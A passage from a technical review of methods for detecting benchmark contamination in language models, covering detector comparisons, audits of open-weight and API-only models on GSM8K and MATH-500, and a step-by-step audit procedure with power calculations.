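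| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1 / 10.6 | 59.8 / 36.4 | 63.0 / 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.7 / 42.3 | 83.8 / 33.3 | 93.1 / 13.1 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity detected 87.6% of the contaminated items in their original form but 29.2% of the paraphrases. Output similarity detected more paraphrases but raised many more false alarms on three of the four models. After subtracting false alarms from detections, perplexity scored 2 to 12 points higher than output similarity on those three models and 29 points lower on Qwen3-8B. Perplexity therefore has no consistent advantage over this text-only method on paraphrases.

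LogitTrace does better than both, but its contaminated and clean items come mostly from different benchmarks, and its neural network may have learned some of the differences between those benchmarks. A fine-tuning experiment suggests that it also responds to exposure. LogitTrace flagged 2.2% of a set of items before the researchers trained a model on them and 45.1% after the heaviest training. By then the model could complete 78.5% of the items word for word, so LogitTrace still missed many that the model had memorised.

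### Contamination that nobody planted

Fine-tuning repeats the same questions at the end of a model's training. Ordinary contamination is much harder to detect because it may consist of a few web pages among trillions of tokens. In a master's thesis at TU Wien, *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) tested detectors under these conditions.

Mathis collected 50 problems with solutions from OpenWebMath, a set of mathematical web pages that developers had used to train four open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Another 50 problems of similar type and difficulty were not in OpenWebMath. Some came from printed German textbooks, some were Mathis's own, and others appeared online only after 2024. Mathis tuned six kinds of detector on 70 of the 100 problems and tested them on the other 30.

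Across the four models, Min-K% had the highest accuracy, at 0.56, but its 95% interval (0.48 to 0.64) included chance accuracy. A text-only test that asks the model to continue the problem from random points scored 0.53, and CDD scored 0.48. None of the detectors was significantly better than chance on any model, and neither was a majority vote among them.

Despite these results, the detectors may have had some signal. With only 30 test problems per model, a detector that was right 65% of the time would pass a one-sided 5% test in only about half of experiments, and it would pass less often at the stricter level Mathis used. Pooling the models gives 120 predictions about the same 30 problems, which carry less information than predictions about 120 separate problems would.

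There may also have been little memorisation to find. With reasoning, the four models solved 28% of the problems they had seen and 20% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap appeared only on the easier problems. The models solved almost none of the AIME and forum problems, even though the solutions had been in their training data.

Mathis judged each problem separately and did not compare zero-reasoning answers with a reference set, so the thesis does not show whether the four metrics of Lan and colleagues would work on such mild contamination. When Lan and colleagues tested the metrics on documented training data, they used widely copied benchmarks that developers had included on purpose, often late in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning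 after the exposure can weaken the signals that many detectors rely on.

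## Two audits: an open-weight model and an API-only model

In most real audits, the developer has not said whether the benchmark was in the training data. Lan and colleagues ran their zero-reasoning test under these conditions on two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen-3 and Qwen2.5-Math, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. They used the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K and the 500 in MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math's developers confirm that they trained it on the training questions of both benchmarks, but this doesn't show whether it also saw the test questions.

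### Qwen-3 on MATH-500

| Metric | Reference set | Benchmark | Gap | Contamination confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26.0% | 29.4% | 3.4 points | 0.715 |
| Consistency | 26.0% | 27.4% | 1.4 points | 0.514 |
| First-token probability | 0.251 | 0.339 | 0.088 | above 0.998 |
| Length-normalised answer probability | 0.192 | 0.275 | 0.083 | above 0.998 |

An auditor without token probabilities would have had only the first two rows. Qwen-3 got 17 more benchmark questions right than reference questions. A confidence of 0.715 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.049. That would be consistent with Qwen-3 getting only the original question right in about 55 pairs and only the reference question right in about 38. With those counts, the 95% interval for the gap is about −0.4 to 7.2 points. The interval includes zero even though the p-value is below 0.05 because the interval is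 two-sided and the test is one-sided.

This is weak evidence of memorised answers. It would be weaker if the auditor had also tested GSM8K, where the confidence for accuracy was 0.501, because correcting for two tests lowers the threshold to 0.025. The auditor would have found nothing using consistency alone. If the true accuracy gap is 3.4 points, the auditor needs about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, twice as many as MATH-500 can supply.

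Luck has almost no effect on the probability metrics. They can show a large gap where accuracy shows a small one, because a memorised answer may become more likely without becoming the most likely answer.

A reference set with less familiar answers could produce the same pattern. This is less likely because the same procedure found no significant gap in either probability metric on the held-out half of Omni-MATH, which also consists of competition problems. An auditor who has the weights can test this explanation directly by pairing the answers with unrelated questions, as described earlier. If the gap survives this test, it is reasonable to conclude that Qwen-3 had seen many of the MATH-500 problems, but this raised its zero-reasoning accuracy by only a few points.

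### Qwen2.5-Math and the need for a baseline

On MATH-500, an auditor with access only to text would have missed the signs of memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math. The model's accuracy was 34.0% on the benchmark and 32.4% on the reference set, with a confidence of 0.520. Consistency scored 0.501, while both probability metrics scored above 0.998.

Lan and colleagues write that the text-only metrics "consistently corroborate" the probability metrics, but their table supports a weaker claim. Of the two text-only metrics, only consistency reaches the 5% level in their first example, Qwen2.5-Math on GSM8K (0.816, p ≈ 0.02), and only accuracy does in their second, Qwen-3 on MATH-500. None of the eight text-only results for the two Qwen models would be significant after a correction for eight tests.

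They also describe Qwen2.5-Math's memorisation as severe on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, length-normalised answer probability has a confidence of 0.998, but the gap is only 0.033 (0.400 against 0.367). The confidence is high in large part because there are 1,319 questions, enough to make even a small gap statistically significant. The gap in first-token probability is 0.019. On GSM1K, which the model cannot have seen, the same two gaps were 0.018 and 0.023. The first-token gap is therefore smaller on GSM8K than on the clean benchmark. The whole-answer gap is 0.015 larger on GSM8K, but a rough calculation from the published p-values puts the margin of error of that difference at about 0.045.

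Qwen-3's results on GSM8K are some evidence that Qwen2.5-Math memorised a few answers. Qwen-3 answered the same questions, and its gaps were only 0.011 and 0.010, so the reference questions are probably not much harder for models in general. The 95% interval for Qwen-3's whole-answer gap is roughly −0.01 to 0.03, which rules out a gap as large as the one on MATH-500 but not a small leak.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5.1

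Lan and colleagues used only generated text for the two OpenAI models. The table gives the accuracy results. The intervals are approximate and are calculated from the published gaps and confidence scores.

| Model and benchmark | Reference set | Benchmark | Gap in points | 95% interval | Contamination confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 52.99% | 55.65% | 2.7 | 0.3 to 5.0 | 0.855 |
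| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 32.93% | 38.00% | 5.1 | 2.0 to 8.1 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.1, GSM8K | 53.68% | 54.89% | 1.2 | −1.1 to 3.5 | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1, MATH-500 | 37.60% | 39.60% | 2.0 | −1.7 to 5.7 | 0.549 |

GPT-4o probably memorised some MATH-500 answers. The p-value is below 0.001, and consistency also indicates memorisation, with a confidence of 0.989. Replies that broke the no-reasoning rule probably did not cause the gap, because they would have shrunk it. GPT-4o solves 33% of the reference questions, so by the earlier formula, $(1-s)\,m$, a gap of 5.1 points means it memorised about 8% of the answers. The main doubt is whether the reference questions are slightly harder for GPT-4o, because the GSM1K control did not include it, only Qwen2.5-Math and DeepSeek-Math.

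GPT-5.1's scores are close to 0.5, which could mean that the model is clean or that its gap is too small for a text-only test to detect. The interval for its gap on MATH-500 extends to 5.7 points, which includes GPT-4o's estimate of 5.1. By the same formula, GPT-5.1 could have memorised up to about 9% of the answers. The two models' gaps differ by 3.1 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the audit doesn't establish that GPT-5.1 is less contaminated than GPT-4o.

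The Qwen results show that a text-only test can miss memorisation that token probabilities detect. Qwen2.5-Math had an accuracy gap of 1.6 points on MATH-500, smaller than GPT-5.1's, but both of its probability metrics were above 0.998. A text-only test would need about 2,800 pairs to detect a true gap of 2 points with 80% power.

Lan and colleagues say that they have no independent evidence of what caused the difference between the two models, and that they are not making a claim about GPT-5.1's training data.

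More evidence may have been available, since at least one developer could get the top alternative tokens from GPT-5.1. That would have been enough to measure or bound the probability of the first token.

### Five commercial models and a failed check

Lau and colleagues' context test checks whether related text helps or hurts next-token predictions. They tried it on Kimi-k2.6, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were all then available through interfaces that accepted prefill. They used up to 100 texts per dataset, which took at most 3,200 calls. All the audits together cost no more than $133.

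The paper describes the audits as exploratory because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. The controls were Reddit posts and AIME problems from 2026. The table shows some of the scores for the three models that continued the text as intended. A higher score suggests that the model had seen the text.

| Text | Kimi-k2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
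| Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| MATH-500 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Reddit, 2026 (control) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| AIME, 2026 (control) | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Wikipedia is in the training data of nearly every large model, so it should have scored well above the controls, but it didn't clearly do so on any of the three. The test therefore failed to detect text that the models had almost certainly seen, so the low scores for GSM8K and MMLU are not evidence that those benchmarks were absent from the training data.

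Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar text so well that context changes few predictions, so there are few changes to count. The controls are also imperfect. There were only 25 AIME problems, and the developers of Kimi-k2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have not published training cutoffs, so those models may have seen some of the 2026 texts. Kimi-k2.6 also had to run at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.

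The Claude audits were unreliable for a different reason. Despite the prefill, Claude answered as an assistant instead of continuing the text in about 93% of replies without context. The models produced the correct next token at about 1% of positions, compared with 73% in the earlier tests with prefill on open models. Most of the changes the test counted came from Claude switching between continuing a text and commenting on it. Opus 4.5's score of 1.00 on MATH-500, which would indicate certain exposure, is based on only three changed predictions in a single document.

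Other text-only tests have also done badly on commercial models. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) applied four of them to passages from arXiv papers and Wikipedia, using six models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The AUCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.57, close to guessing, though these tests judge single passages, which is harder than judging a whole benchmark. In one test, the model had to pick the original passage from among three paraphrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 92% of the older arXiv passages, but also on 82% of passages published after its training data ended. An auditor without the newer passages would have mistaken the 92% for strong evidence of memorisation.

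### A procedure for an audit

The main metric depends on what the exact model being audited returns for a test request and on whether the auditor has the correct answers.

| Available from the model | Correct answers known | Main metric | Secondary metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a supplied answer | Yes | Length-normalised answer probability | First-token probability, accuracy |
| Top alternatives only | Yes | First-token probability | Accuracy |
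| Text only | Yes | Accuracy | Consistency |
| Text only | No | Consistency | None |

In the second row, accuracy may be the better main metric if the model writes numbers digit by digit, because wrong answers that start with the correct digit would also score well on first-token probability. If the model's reasoning cannot be switched off, only a clear gap is informative.

**2. Reference questions need new answers as well as new wording.** *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) fine-tuned four models on the original wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Relative to questions that were not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. An auditor who compared only originals with paraphrases would have seen a difference of about 6 points.

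**3. Clean control.** The auditor runs the same comparison on questions the model cannot have seen and subtracts the resulting gap from the benchmark gap. The control set should be about as large as the audited set. Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on 200 questions per benchmark but had only 40 to 60 control questions, so their corrected intervals were very wide. They claim contamination only if both the original and the corrected interval exclude zero, a rule that would detect a real ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

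The control must also use the same scoring method as the audit. On the control questions for ARC, a multiple-choice science benchmark, OLMo-2 had a gap of 1.3 points when scored on the probabilities of the options and 8.8 points when scored on the letter it generated.

**4. Rehearsing the text-only test on an open model.** The auditor runs the accuracy or consistency test on an open-weight model and checks the result against that model's token probabilities. A rehearsal on Qwen-3 would have shown that accuracy on 500 questions can barely detect memorisation that is easy to detect with token probabilities. A model that the auditor has fine-tuned on half the benchmark is even better for rehearsal, because the auditor then knows the right result.

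The rehearsal also gives a rough idea of how small a leak the audit could find. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, start from the effect size $e$, which is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen ones. With $m$ questions, a one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a leak if the share of the benchmark that leaked is at least about

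$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.49}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

If $e$ is 0.5 and the audit has 500 questions, the smallest detectable share is 22%. This assumes the average for unseen questions is known precisely, so the smallest detectable share in a real audit would be somewhat larger.

The formula overestimates power for small samples. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes for nine test cases, the actual power was between 1% and 74%, below the 80% target. Simulating the planned test on scores from the rehearsal worked better. It gave a sample size in eight of the nine cases, with power between 79% and 92%. Neither method fully solves the problem of choosing a sample size for an API-only model, because its effect size may differ from the open model's. The effect will be smaller if the API-only model can solve more questions silently.

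**5. The plan should be fixed before the test.** It names the main metric, the number of pairs, the significance level, the answer-reading script and the rule for dropping pairs. It should also set a generous token limit for any answers with full reasoning. Opoku and Banahene registered a limit of 320 tokens, which cut off 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies on GSM8K. With a limit of 768, no reply was cut off, and accuracy on the original questions rose from 71% to 93%. They published both results and labelled the second an amendment, which is a good way to handle a mistake in the plan.

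**6. Report enough for others to judge the result.** The table does this for GPT-5.1 on MATH-500.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Metric and sample | Accuracy, 500 pairs |
| Scores | 39.6% on the benchmark, 37.6% on the reference set |
| Gap and 95% interval | 2.0 points, about −1.7 to 5.7 |
| Direct answers | 99.2% on the benchmark, 98.6% on the reference set |
| Hidden reasoning | No reasoning tokens in any reply |
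| Clean control | None for this model |
| Smallest gap detectable with 80% power | About 5 points |
| Verdict | No evidence of memorised answers; the test could easily miss a gap below 5 points |

### When the metrics disagree

The auditor bases the verdict on the main metric, because picking the highest of four scores after the test raises the risk of a false alarm. The other metrics can reveal a measurement problem or indicate what kind of effect the auditor has found.

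If the two sets differ in token probabilities but not in accuracy, the auditor should first check whether they also differ in answer length, first digits or formatting. If the probability gap remains after correcting for these, the model has probably seen the questions, and the accuracy interval gives an upper bound on how much that raised its zero-reasoning score. For Qwen-3 on MATH-500, the bound is about 7 points. The effect on the published score, which normally comes from answers with full reasoning, may be much smaller.

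The opposite case, a gap in accuracy but not in whole-answer probability, should be rare and usually indicates a fault. For example, a script may misread longer reference answers, or teacher forcing may take probabilities from the wrong position or score a spelling that the model doesn't use. The auditor can find most of these faults by reading the replies to the pairs where only the benchmark question was marked correct.

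If the only disagreement is between the two probability metrics, the whole-answer metric is usually more reliable. Accuracy likewise takes precedence over consistency when the answers are known.
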